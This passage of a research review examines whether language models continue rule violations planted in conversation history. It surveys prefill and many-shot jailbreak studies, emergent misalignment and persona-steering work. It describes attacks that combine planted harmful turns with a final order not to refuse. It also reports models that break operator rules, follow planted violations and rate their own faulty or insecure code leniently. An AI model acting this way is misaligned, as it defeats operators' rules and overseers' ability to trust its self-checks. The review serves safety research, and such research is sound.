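It is less clear how much of the difference is due to wording, because the histories also differ in length and in what the user says. The final message was also always the same request for a more detailed example, which follows naturally from CHASE's own conversations but may not suit a history from DRA.

That final message is the main reason not to treat 98.3% as a measure of persistence. It includes orders not to refuse and to leave out legal and ethical comments. A model might comply because of these orders, the planted violations, or both. Sending the same message after a harmless conversation on the same subject would show how much the violations add. The plain requests in the last row can't serve as that control because they lack both the history and the orders.

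Repeated tries also inflate the success rate. CHASE prepares up to six conversations for each request and, if one history fails, tries the next. Successful attacks on GPT-3.5 took an average of 2.12 queries. If every request had six histories and each worked 47% of the time, independently of the others, successful attacks would take about two tries on average, and 98% of requests would succeed within six. Both numbers are close to the reported ones, so a single history may have worked closer to half the time. If DRA and CFA supplied fewer usable histories per request, they had fewer chances to succeed, which would exaggerate their disadvantage.

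CHASE could measure an authorship gap by adding one condition. The researchers would send the four opening messages to GPT-3.5 itself, keep the conversations in which it gave harmful answers, and follow them with the same final message. They could compare the results with those from transferred conversations on the same requests, allowing one try each. Without that condition, the study shows that one model's violations can help jailbreak another, but not whether the target's own violations would have worked better.

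*PsychJail* took conversations that had succeeded against one model and replayed them against three others without adapting them. The replays succeeded 41% of the time when the original target was Mistral 7B and 67% when it was Gemma 2 9B. This tests planted turns only if the first model's replies stay in the history. If the new model writes its own replies, it tests only whether the user's messages work on more than one model. In either case, the rates are weak evidence about persistence, because most of the original successes came in the first reply.

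### What happens after a model breaks a rule unprompted

The best evidence on genuine violations comes from a study without jailbreak prompts. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The system message mentions an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1,000. Suppliers with the required certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others, and the assistant breaks the rule by recommending a supplier without it. They ran each condition 25 times, so a model's violations and compliant replies came from the same request, apart from the order of the suppliers. This is close to the repeated-sampling design recommended earlier.

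In some conversations, the user then asked the assistant to double-check its choice, without mentioning the regulation. The table covers one condition, where the system message describes the regulation as a fact, not a command, and warns of a small fine that is unlikely to be imposed. It includes the seven models that have results after both kinds of first reply.

| Model | Breaks the rule after breaking it | Breaks the rule after keeping it | Difference, in points |
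|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100% | 10% | 90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 0% | 86 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% | 0% | 84 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 75% | 5% | 70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38% | 0% | 38 |

Okamoto and colleagues report 22 recovery rates for this neutral question across models and fine levels. Only four are above half and seven are zero, which is less encouraging than their statement that violations frequently correct themselves after the question. Compliant replies were much more stable, usually surviving the same question at least 80% of the time.

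The differences in the table can be read as a measure of persistence, but they probably overstate it. The comparison reply recommends a certified supplier, which may make later compliance more likely, as a refusal would. A neutral first reply, such as a question about the delivery date, would be a better baseline. The samples are also small. DeepSeek kept the rule in only about a fifth of its first replies in this condition, so its 0% probably rests on about five conversations.

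Both replies concern the same purchase, so a model that repeats its recommendation may just be weighing the same prices and delivery times and reaching the same answer. Asking about another purchase, with different suppliers, would show whether the violation carries over to a new decision.

A clear correction worked far better than a neutral question. When the user said that the regulation required a certified supplier and asked the assistant to revisit its choice, the assistant switched to a certified supplier at least 89% of the time in 20 of the 22 cases. In Shnaidman's study, by contrast, a retraction by the user rarely undid the effect of earlier pressure. The high rate here is encouraging for anyone supervising such an assistant, but the assistant could recover just by following the user's instruction, so the result doesn't show that the earlier violation had stopped influencing it.

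Models sometimes recovered less often after a violation made under pressure. Okamoto and colleagues report that Kimi recovered 62% of the time after an ordinary violation but only 20% after one that followed a remark about a tight budget. However, only the 20% condition's system message told the assistant to obey all laws whatever the user asked. With that instruction in both conditions, the figures are 50% and 20%. DeepSeek's recovery fell from 14% to zero on the same comparison, while Mistral and GLM 4.7 Flash barely changed.

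Under both the consistency and character accounts, a good excuse for the first violation should weaken persistence. Kimi's result seems to conflict with this prediction but doesn't test it. The budget is still tight when the user asks for a double-check, so the excuse also applies to the second reply. A jailbreak prompt that stays in the history likewise still applies to later replies. To test the prediction, the user would have to say, before asking again, that the money had arrived.

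Good behavior under pressure could also persist. Okamoto and colleagues looked at conversations with an instruction to obey the law, in which DeepSeek first recommended a certified supplier and the user then passed on a manager's order to buy the cheapest option. DeepSeek kept its recommendation 25% of the time when the first message had contained no pressure, and 95% of the time when it had already rejected a similar appeal to a manager's authority. They interpret this as commitment, but a model that copies patterns could do the same, because the history contains an example of the assistant rejecting that kind of appeal. GLM's rate fell from 50% to zero, so the effect isn't universal.

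### The comparison that is still missing

None of these seven studies measures the authorship gap. *CHASE* includes only planted violations, while Okamoto and colleagues include only genuine ones. Tang and colleagues include both, but they changed the content of the replies as well as their authorship. Huang and colleagues compare stored replies with a model's own, but they measure the quality of answers rather than rule-breaking.

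The purchasing assistant experiment would be the easiest of these to extend. The assistant's violations are short, harmless and easy to match, because two replies can recommend the same uncertified supplier for the same reason in different words. The researchers could take the conversations in which a model broke the rule, replace its recommendation with another model's or a person's, and ask about a new purchase. They would need more than 25 runs per condition, since with only 25 a gap of 15 points would be well within the margin of error.

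## Whether models can tell planted turns from their own

One way to test whether a model can tell planted turns from its own is to ask it whether it wrote a given message. Researchers have also measured the model's predictions, because unfamiliar text can change them without the model reporting anything odd. Neither method shows whether the model will go along with the planted turn in its next reply, which is what matters for persistence.

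### Entropy and surprise

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether a model's predictions depend on who wrote the text it is processing. They used two quantities. The *surprise* of a token measures how unlikely the model considered it just before it appeared:

surprise = −log p(token)

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p × log p

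where the sum runs over every possible next token. With natural logarithms, the unit of both is the nat. Entropy is also the average surprise when the model picks the token itself.

Suppose the restaurant assistant is about to explain the rich sauce, and gives "simmering" a probability of 70%, "stock" 20% and "butter" 10%. The entropy is 0.80 nats. "Simmering" would have a surprise of 0.36 nats and "butter" 2.30. If the model picks the word, the average surprise is 0.80. If an experimenter picks it, and chooses "butter" 60% of the time and the others 20% each, the average rises to 1.77. Over a whole message, a person's choices can leave a trace even though no single word looks out of place. (The trace can also go the other way, since a writer who always picks the most obvious word will be less surprising than the model.)

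Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. That difference could come from the subject matter or the chat format. For a fairer comparison, the researchers had five chat models from different developers answer the same 20 prompts. They then ran each model on all five sets of answers, formatted as assistant turns, and averaged its entropy over the tokens.

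All five models had their lowest entropy on their own answers. This result depends on whether the model reading an answer also wrote it, because if one model's prose had just been more predictable, its answers would have produced the lowest entropy in every model.

Llama's entropy was lower on its own text even when the researchers presented it as a user's message or removed the chat markers, but it was lowest when they presented the text as the assistant's.

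### Which models show the effect

Models with about 2 billion parameters showed almost no difference between their own text and other models'. The difference grew with size and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. A small model may therefore show no authorship gap because it doesn't pick up the traces that a larger one would.

The effect was also nearly absent in base models, which have had no chat training. In the main comparison, however, the base version of Llama processed the chat version's answers, so none of the text was its own. A test on OLMo 3 32B avoided this problem. Its developers released checkpoints from several stages of training, and each checkpoint processed text it had written. The base model showed no advantage for its own text. An advantage appeared after training on example replies, but only under the assistant's label. It spread to the other formats after training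 on pairs of better and worse replies, and grew a little after training with rewards for answers that could be verified as correct.

The effect appeared surprisingly early, given that in the first two of these stages the model learns from a fixed set of replies rather than ones it writes during training. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback loop in which chat training makes the model more confident when it writes as the assistant, so its own replies contain few surprising tokens, and this unsurprising text makes it more confident still.

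They tested the second half of this loop by adding a single token to a fixed text and measuring how the model's entropy changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(change in H) ÷ H ≈ a × (S − H) ÷ H + β

S is the surprise of the added token, so (S − H) ÷ H measures how much more surprising it was than expected. In the sauce example, this is −0.56 for "simmering" and +1.87 for "butter". The slope a was similar for base and chat models. The constant β was close to zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative at the start of an assistant reply, where entropy fell even if the token was exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity toward patterns associated with high or low surprise, its entropy rose or fell accordingly. Surprise is therefore a cause of the change in entropy, although they don't claim it is the only one.

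The experiments don't show that a model behaves differently after someone else's text. A model with higher entropy is less certain of its next word, which could make it easier to steer either away from a planted violation or further into one. A model's own violations may also be less familiar to it than its ordinary replies. When Llama wrote in one persona, such as a pirate, and then processed the text in another, its entropy was higher than when the personas matched. If breaking a rule resembles a change of persona, the difference between genuine and planted violations will be smaller than the grid suggests.

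### What a model goes by when asked

Asvin G. and Lindsey also gave Llama 3.1 70B open questions, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and then asked it whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. In 50 runs of each question, the chat model's answers were about the same topic far more often than the base model's, which suggests that the chat model's topic is largely fixed before it writes its first word.

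The researchers then started the answer with "Haggis is", taken from the model's own reply to a request to describe haggis, so that only the choice of food, and not the style, came from them. On five of the eight topics tested, short openings like this reliably led the model to report a prefill, assigning that answer a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

Next, the researchers altered the intermediate results that the model saves for each token and reuses later. They replaced the results stored for the open question with those for the request to describe haggis, and left the visible text unchanged. The probability that the model reported a prefill fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. When the model had chosen its own food, swapping in the results for haggis made it wrongly report a prefill. This worked on all eight topics, although the point at which the researchers had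 to make the swap varied.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer and was about to give its verdict. The model therefore seems to wait until it has to report before comparing the answer with what the question would have led it to say. The researchers also tested whether surprise played a part by splitting the swap's effect into a component along the model's internal patterns for entropy and surprise, and the rest. The surprise component left the verdict unchanged, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. A model can therefore register foreign text in its predictions and still fail to report it, because registering and reporting use different mechanisms.

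This evidence comes from one model and from unfinished replies, not planted past turns. If the same comparison applies to past turns, models should recognize a planted violation more easily when it follows an ordinary question than when it follows a jailbreak prompt, since the jailbreak prompt would have made a violation more likely anyway. They should also mistake some of their own violations for planted ones. For example, an assistant that names miso once in a hundred replies was probably going to talk about simmering instead, so its own rare slip may look planted.

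### Detection and resistance

*Detection* means that a model correctly says, when asked, that a turn was not its own. *Resistance* means that its next reply departs from the planted turn's direction, whether or not it mentions the source. Wang and colleagues measured both in the experiments that included the choice between indie games and blockbusters.

The researchers started with 1,527 everyday choices, such as tea or coffee, and worded each in seven ways. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. This showed what the model would have said without interference. The questions also contain nothing to refuse, so a changed answer can't be a reaction to harmful content.

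Besides the unfinished answers and complete past turns, the researchers planted passages of reasoning that broke off in the middle. The reasoning was either for or against the model's usual choice. After the model replied, they asked it whether all of its earlier words were its own.

When planted text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged about a third of the reasoning and unfinished answers but only 9% of the past turns. It never flagged an unaltered conversation. The breakdown for past turns follows, with two approximate figures calculated from the 9% total.

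| | Departs from the planted choice | Goes along with the planted choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Says the turn was not its own** | About 5% | 4% |
| **Says the turn was its own** | 28% | About 63% |

Most of the resistance came without detection. With unfinished answers, Opus more often flagged the text and went along with it anyway (28% of cases) than resisted without flagging it (12%). Across all models, kinds of planting and directions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08, so a tester can't infer one from the other.

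The 9% is a cautious estimate because the researchers made the model answer immediately. They measure detection by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of planted turns a model flags and the share of genuine turns it correctly identifies as its own. Flagging 9% with no false alarms gives about 55%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Opus's balanced accuracy on opposing past turns rose to around 70% when it could reason first, or when the question explained how planting works and what to look for. A question that didn't mention tampering produced lower scores than the standard question.

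Another problem is that the researchers asked about authorship only after the model had given its final choice. If the model had reversed the planted answer, the transcript contained a contradiction that it could use as a clue. In half of the cases where Opus flagged a planted past turn and explained why, it cited such a contradiction. Some detection may therefore be a result of resistance rather than its cause.

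### Style and preference

To find out which features reveal that a turn was planted, Wang and colleagues compared text the tested model had written on instruction with versions that another model had reworded. The rewording changed only the style, not the position or arguments.

Style had a large effect on detection for Claude models. Rewording a text multiplied the odds of a flag by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 23 for Haiku 4.5. If Opus flagged 10% of texts in its own wording, for example, it would flag 34% of reworded ones. Gemini 3 Flash showed no effect of style, but its odds of flagging a text were 3.7 times higher when the text opposed its preference.

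Style had a small and inconsistent effect on resistance, while opposition to the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by between 6.5 and 32 in all eight models. Part of that difference is built into the measure, because a model can't depart from planted text that already argues for what it prefers without giving up its own preference. The small effect of style is more informative, because it suggests that most of the resistance doesn't depend on recognizing the writer.

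Two further tests support this. The researchers repeated the experiment with questions Opus had answered less consistently. Resistance rose steeply with the consistency of the original preference, while detection hardly changed. They also gave the writing model five of the tested model's real answers to imitate. For Opus, detection fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for unfinished answers and from 9% to zero for past turns. Resistance also fell, but by less.

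Some models that seemed unable to detect planted text may have needed a bigger difference in style. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of planted texts in capital letters with rows of exclamation points, 33% in pirate dialect and 96% in a babyish internet slang. DeepSeek V3 flagged none of the capital-letter or pirate texts and only 7.5% of the slang. These rewrites may also draw a model into playing a part, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary planted turns, but they show that a model that rarely detects one style may detect another more often.

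The researchers also tried 331 questions with higher stakes, about ethics and about whether the model would endorse statements such as wanting more power. With planted reasoning, resistance in Opus rose from 49% to 87%, while balanced accuracy on detection fell from 67% to 53%. In the 493 replies they examined where Opus had resisted, they found essentially none in which it disowned the text. Opus instead criticized the question or apologized for a mistake of its own. These questions are closer to a planted violation than a choice of drink is, and the results suggest that a model can firmly reject objectionable text while still treating it as something it wrote.

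### Clues that have little to do with authorship

A model may judge authorship correctly for reasons that wouldn't apply in a real conversation. Some companies, including Anthropic, don't let outsiders write in their models' hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put the planted reasoning in the visible reply, inside a tag that marks it as thinking. When Opus flagged this text and gave reasons, 97% of its explanations cited an odd structure, mostly the visible tag. Its detection rate for planted reasoning may therefore be a poor measure of how well it would recognize foreign reasoning placed in its hidden reasoning.

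The researchers found a less obvious clue in longer transcripts. When their testing software reloaded saved conversations with GPT-5.2, it added a hidden tag containing an encoded message number to the assistant's turns. The software's viewer didn't show the tag, but the model under test received it. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Leaving the tags in changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on ordinary chats. On programming tasks the rate moved about 9 points in the opposite direction, but with only 47 transcripts in each condition, that could be chance. Experimenters therefore need to inspect the request the model receives.

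Models also judged authorship by how well the work had gone. On programming tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a successful transcript than a failed one. In one case, Gemini responded to a repair made by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. In a persistence test, a model might therefore disown a violation because it looks like a failure, regardless of who wrote it.

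That possibility also makes results from tests of continued misconduct hard to interpret. In one such test, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the planted histories, but the researchers had no genuine misconduct by Opus for comparison, so they couldn't tell how often it would have disowned misconduct that was really its own.

Models hardly ever mention tampering unprompted. Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations, replaced one assistant message in most copies, and asked 14 models to continue them. The models gave 38,808 replies in total, and fewer than 1% of each model's replies mentioned tampering. But when asked to rate how suspicious a message was, Opus 4.6 gave ratings that would rank a replaced message above an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models did worse than guessing.

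The tested models had not written the original messages either, so they had to pick out the message that didn't match its neighbors, which is a slightly different ability from recognizing their own writing. Still, a model's failure to mention a planted turn is weak evidence that the model missed it. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), an earlier post by several of the same researchers, also described the ability to notice planted turns as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

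### Whether models disown harmful answers

These experiments use everyday choices rather than harmful content, which makes the results cleaner but leaves out the case that jailbreak researchers care about. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,085 harmful requests. They wrote the opening of a compliant reply, let the model finish it, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident.

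*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* raised the question. It found that models have some ability to recall their earlier internal states and tell them apart from text they were given. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often a model said it had intended a prefilled reply, and how often it said the same of replies it wrote without a prefill. They call the difference between these rates the *recognition gap*. The table shows results for five of the ten models, on requests where the prefill changed whether the reply was safe.

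| Model | Claims its natural reply | Claims the prefilled reply | Recognition gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 87% | 13% | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 9% | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15% | 7% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 23% | 4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68% | 77% | −9 |

On average, models claimed 25.3% of the prefilled replies as their own. This figure alone makes them look better at recognition than they are, because they claimed only 48% of the replies they had written freely. Llama 3.2 3B claimed just 7% of the prefilled replies, but this is no sign of skill because it disowned nearly everything.

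Even the recognition gap reflects content as well as authorship. On most of these requests the natural reply was safe and the prefilled one was harmful, so a model could produce a large gap by denying authorship of anything harmful. To separate the two, the researchers prefilled some replies with a harmless passage on an unrelated subject, which the model had written in answer to another question. Across all the requests, the gap for Qwen3 14B fell from 42 points with harmful prefills to about zero with harmless ones. Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern, so the apparent recognition in both models was a reaction to harmful content.

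Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, had a gap of 13 points with harmful prefills and 34 with harmless ones, so it was responding to something other than harm. It may have been reacting to off-topic text rather than to authorship, since anyone would think a passage about photosynthesis was a mistake at the start of an answer to a different question. A better control would use harmless text that fits the request.

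The models also explained their answers more in terms of harm than authorship. In about half of their denials, Llama cited its policies and Gemma blamed a failure of its safety protocols. When the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusing in six models, the recognition gap fell to within 6 points of zero in all of them. But in the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, removing a random pattern also narrowed the gap, and in Qwen3 14B it did so about as much as removing the refusal pattern. The evidence that refusal plays a special role is therefore stronger for some models than for others.

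The wording of the question also changed the results. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not the reply had been prefilled. Qwen3 14B thus went from the largest gap of any model to none.

Another weakness is how the replies were sorted. Of the Qwen replies counted as claims of intent, 62.5% mainly restated the model's ethical principles. In one example the researchers quote, the model replies that it doesn't produce such content, which sounds more like a denial. The automatic classifier agreed reasonably well with human labels overall, but these borderline replies make the exact rates uncertain.

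### Leniency toward a model's own actions

Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate actions in different positions in a conversation and found evidence that authorship affects judgment even if the model never mentions it. In one experiment, GPT-5 rated the correctness of its own code. When the code appeared in a user's message, a working solution would have scored above a faulty one 99% of the time. When the same code appeared in an earlier assistant turn, the figure fell to 92%, mostly because GPT-5 gave faulty code higher marks.

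Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99% in both positions when it rated the same code from GPT-5, so the assistant label alone didn't cause the leniency, at least in that model. Because the researchers compared ratings of the same code in different positions, a preference for familiar style or a failure to notice certain bugs alone can't explain the effect.

Leniency could have serious consequences for an agent that checks its own work. In one setting, models wrote insecure code after following instructions hidden in the files, and they were five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as their own. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently help. The pattern had exceptions, though. Models also gave lower risk ratings to some computer actions they had not produced when these appeared under the assistant's label.

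If models also judge their own rule violations leniently, genuine violations could persist more than planted ones, because the model would see less reason to change course. This link between judgment and behavior is untested. A model could rate an earlier leak as harmless and still keep the next secret, or rate it as serious and leak again. Still, the result means that recognition can affect the authorship gap in two ways, by making a model more forgiving of its own turns and more resistant to foreign ones.

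### Why a model refuses after a planted turn

Suppose a planted reply reveals that the secret ingredient in the house sauce is miso, and the assistant then refuses to name the secret ingredient in the dipping sauce. The assistant may have responded to signs that the planted reply wasn't its own, or it may keep secrets so reliably that one earlier violation makes no difference. If the rule concerns dangerous information, the harmful words in the planted turn may also have been enough to trigger a refusal. The violation rate is the same in all three cases, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

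To test for recognition, the experimenter can compare how the model responds after a violation it wrote itself and after a paraphrase in another writer's words. If the model refuses more often after the paraphrase, it is responding to the difference in wording, whether or not it can report that difference. Another check reverses the filter that Wang and colleagues used. Suppose the model recommends dumplings half the time and noodles the other half. The experimenter plants a recommendation for dumplings, in the model's own style or the other writer's, and asks for a final choice. If the model abandons the dumplings more often when the recommendation is in the other writer's style, preference can't be the reason, because the model has no stable preference between the two dishes.

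A stable preference should show up in how firmly the model keeps the rule when the history contains no violation. The experimenter can rank the restaurants by how often the assistant names tamarind after a neutral turn, using separate runs so that chance doesn't distort the ranking. If refusals after a planted violation follow that order and the wording makes no difference, preference is enough to explain them. If the model keeps nearly every secret after a neutral turn, ranking the restaurants will take many runs.

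The sauce test rules out harmful content as a cause by design. For a rule that involves harmful material, two of the earlier controls help identify the cause. If refusals increase when the user quotes the violation, the content is at least part of the cause. If they increase after a neutral turn in the same foreign style, the style is at least part of the cause. The final request must be one that the model sometimes grants after a neutral turn, because otherwise refusals can't increase.

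To measure detection, it is best to make a separate copy of the conversation before the model writes its next reply, and ask there whether it wrote the earlier turns. The model then can't use its own change of course as a clue, and the question can't influence the behavior under test. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in the system message that some text might not be its own, its resistance to opposing text rose by 17 to 45 points. With the warning, Opus also abandoned its earlier answer in 12% of conversations with genuine past turns, up from 1%. The experimenter should ask the same question after genuine violations as well as ordinary replies, since a model may deny having written its own rare violations. Trying at least two wordings would show how much the answer depends on the phrasing of the question.

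Even if the detection rate is accurate, recognition may explain little of an authorship gap. In the example with 400 restaurants, the gap was 15 points. Suppose the assistant can identify 9% of the planted turns, and that doing so lowers the violation rate in those conversations from 46%, the rate after genuine violations, to 4%, the rate after neutral turns. The overall rate would fall by only 0.09 × 42 ≈ 4 points. Even if all of those conversations would otherwise have ended in a leak and recognition prevented every one, it would account for only 9 points. The rest of the gap would have to come from traces that affect the model without its reporting them, or from differences in content that the experimenter failed to match.

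## Whether a planted violation changes conduct on unrelated matters

Breadth, or how far a violation's effect spreads to rules it didn't break, is the best measure for distinguishing the character account from its rivals. After a planted leak of the miso, copying can explain why the assistant also names the tamarind. It can't explain why the assistant starts exceeding a word limit that every earlier reply respected, whereas a changed character could explain both.

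The character account also predicts how large the spread should be. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a violation after a plain request raised the probability of a rule-breaking assistant to 91%. Suppose that such an assistant exceeds the word limit half the time, and the default Assistant 10% of the time. The predicted rate is then

0.91 × 0.50 + 0.09 × 0.10 ≈ 46%

If the violation followed a strong jailbreak prompt, which left the rule-breaker at 3%, the same calculation gives 11%, barely above the default. If the model allows for the possibility that the violation was inserted, and in that case treats the next reply as the default Assistant's, the figure is 28%. An experimenter who uses jailbreak prompts to get violations could therefore find almost no change in conduct on unrelated matters even if the character account is right.

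### Fewer refusals without a new character

A model can also break several rules simply because it has become less inclined to refuse. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, showed that this is different from broad misalignment. After training on 6,000 insecure-code tasks of the kind mentioned earlier, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this spread beyond the training task *emergent misalignment*.

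Other models, trained for comparison to stop refusing harmful requests, granted those requests but didn't become broadly misaligned. The models trained on insecure code typically kept refusing openly harmful requests, yet gave harmful answers to innocent questions. A test made up only of forbidden requests would have identified the wrong models as broadly misaligned. A breadth test therefore needs some questions that the assistant has no reason to refuse.

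Harmful behavior can also spread more to some prompts than to others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 2,000 chat prompts lay from the training data, using a model's internal activity before the extra training. After training on insecure code, models gave less harmful answers the further a prompt was from that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 across four models. Without the extra training, the correlation averaged −0.08 when the models were told to be evil and +0.43 when they were shown eight evil answers.

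Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't install a general evil persona. Their comparison with prompted models is weaker than it looks, because they measured distance from the insecure code even for those models, which had never received it. Measuring the prompted models' distance from the eight evil answers would have been fairer, and a study of planted turns could likewise measure distance from the planted violation. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues instead that broad misalignment is an acquired character that prompts can also activate, but its evidence from inside the models is correlational.

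A null result could also mean that the test questions were too unlike the planted violation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes trained models that behave well on ordinary questions but misbehave when the questions contain cues from the training material. A planted leak might similarly affect only questions that sound like a chat with a restaurant, so tests of unrelated rules should use the same setting as the violation.

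### Eight bad answers in the prompt

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues found that bad examples can have broad effects without any training, and that telling the model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that earlier experiments of this kind used repeated blocks of prompt and response, with a final empty response for the model to fill in. That format exposes the model to bad advice and also prompts it to produce more.

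Liu and colleagues varied only the presentation of sets of eight answers, which contained either risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64 questions after each of ten sets per topic. When the bad answers appeared as a plain-text dialogue, 31% of replies were misaligned after the financial advice and 32% after the sports advice. When they appeared as excerpts from documents, the rates were below 1%. The dialogue rates were nearly the same on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime.

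Another experiment put the answers in actual assistant messages or in the output of a software tool. In half the runs, the final user message also asked the model to continue the earlier pattern of responses. The table gives the share of misaligned replies to 35 new questions, with 105 replies per cell.

| How the bad answers appeared | Gemini 3.1, finance | Gemini 3.1, sports | Grok 4.1, finance | Grok 4.1, sports |
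|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant messages | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Assistant messages, with a request to continue | 52.4% | 45.7% | 35.2% | 19.0% |
| Tool output | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool output, with a request to continue | 44.8% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The assistant messages were planted, because the answers came from a published dataset. The first row is therefore the closest published result to a test of whether planted violations change conduct on unrelated matters, and it shows that eight violations had almost no effect. The judge model probably missed few misaligned replies here, since a person who checked 16 replies from the runs without the request found none misaligned.

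The request to continue raised the rates sharply, but a model could comply simply because it was following an instruction. The request asked for the same attitude and decision rule as before, which after harmful examples means giving reckless advice. In a related test with safe examples, the same kind of request produced no misaligned replies. Grok's results suggest that the assistant's label matters when there is a request to continue, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

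On the same 35 questions, Gemini gave misaligned replies 53% to 68% of the time after a plain-text dialogue, but 1% to 5% of the time after real assistant messages. This is hard to explain with the character account, because messages under the assistant's own label should be better evidence of what the assistant is like. It is equally hard to explain with the idea that models trust whatever carries that label. The difference may arise because models treat an empty slot at the end of a document as a request to complete it, but treat a new chat turn as a fresh question. Whatever the reason, high rates from plain-text examples are a poor guide to the effect of planted turns.

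Adding examples didn't raise the rate either. In a series of tests with the plain-text format, Gemini's rate for finance was about 40% with two to eight examples, 27% with 16 and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. Many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, grew stronger with more examples, and a simple Bayesian account predicts the same here. But the series used a single set of examples, so the particular examples added to the longer prompts may have caused the decline.

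Most other models changed little. Grok gave misaligned replies 11% of the time with the plain-text finance examples, and Kimi K2.5 did so 6% of the time with examples of false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but each condition had only 32 replies, so the true rate could be as high as about 10%. In open models, Liu and colleagues found no consistent effect, even with 128 examples.

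*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes versions of OpenAI's o3-mini that researchers rewarded for giving incorrect advice. In their written reasoning, these models mentioned personas other than ChatGPT, such as "AntiGPT" or an "edgy persona", on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice did. This fits the character account, but the training had changed the models' parameters, which a planted turn doesn't do. The personas may also accompany the bad advice without causing it.

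### Measuring distance from the default Assistant

Researchers can also look for a change of character in the model's internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions under five instructions per role, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They discarded replies that didn't express the role and averaged the model's internal activity over the rest. They then subtracted the average of the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies. The result is a direction, the *Assistant Axis*, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its default persona.

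The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with coding and writing kept the tested models near the Assistant end, while conversations that resembled therapy or pressed the models about their own nature moved them away from it. The content of the latest user message predicted much of a reply's position (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but little of the change since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues infer that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. If so, an ordinary question could undo much of any shift in character that a planted violation caused.

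One of their conversations supports this. A jailbreak prompt had Qwen play a broker of insider information, and the model moved far from the Assistant end and answered unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research. The model drifted back, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. The earlier table of predictions was based on the assumption that turns in which no rule is at stake are weak evidence about character. This case suggests that helpful replies to ordinary questions may count as evidence for the default Assistant. The questions about parking that fill the gap in a persistence test may therefore weaken the effect being measured.

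Position on the axis is also somewhat related to conduct. Lu and colleagues had the models answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then sent a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. However, the instruction to play the role was still in the conversation, so the first reply may have had no effect of its own. It is also hard to tell from distance alone which character has replaced the Assistant. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

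Better causal evidence comes from limiting the movement, which the researchers call *activation capping*. At each token they update the internal activity h by

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, h·v is the current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the formula moves it up to 5. A position of 7 stays as it is. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama in this way cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

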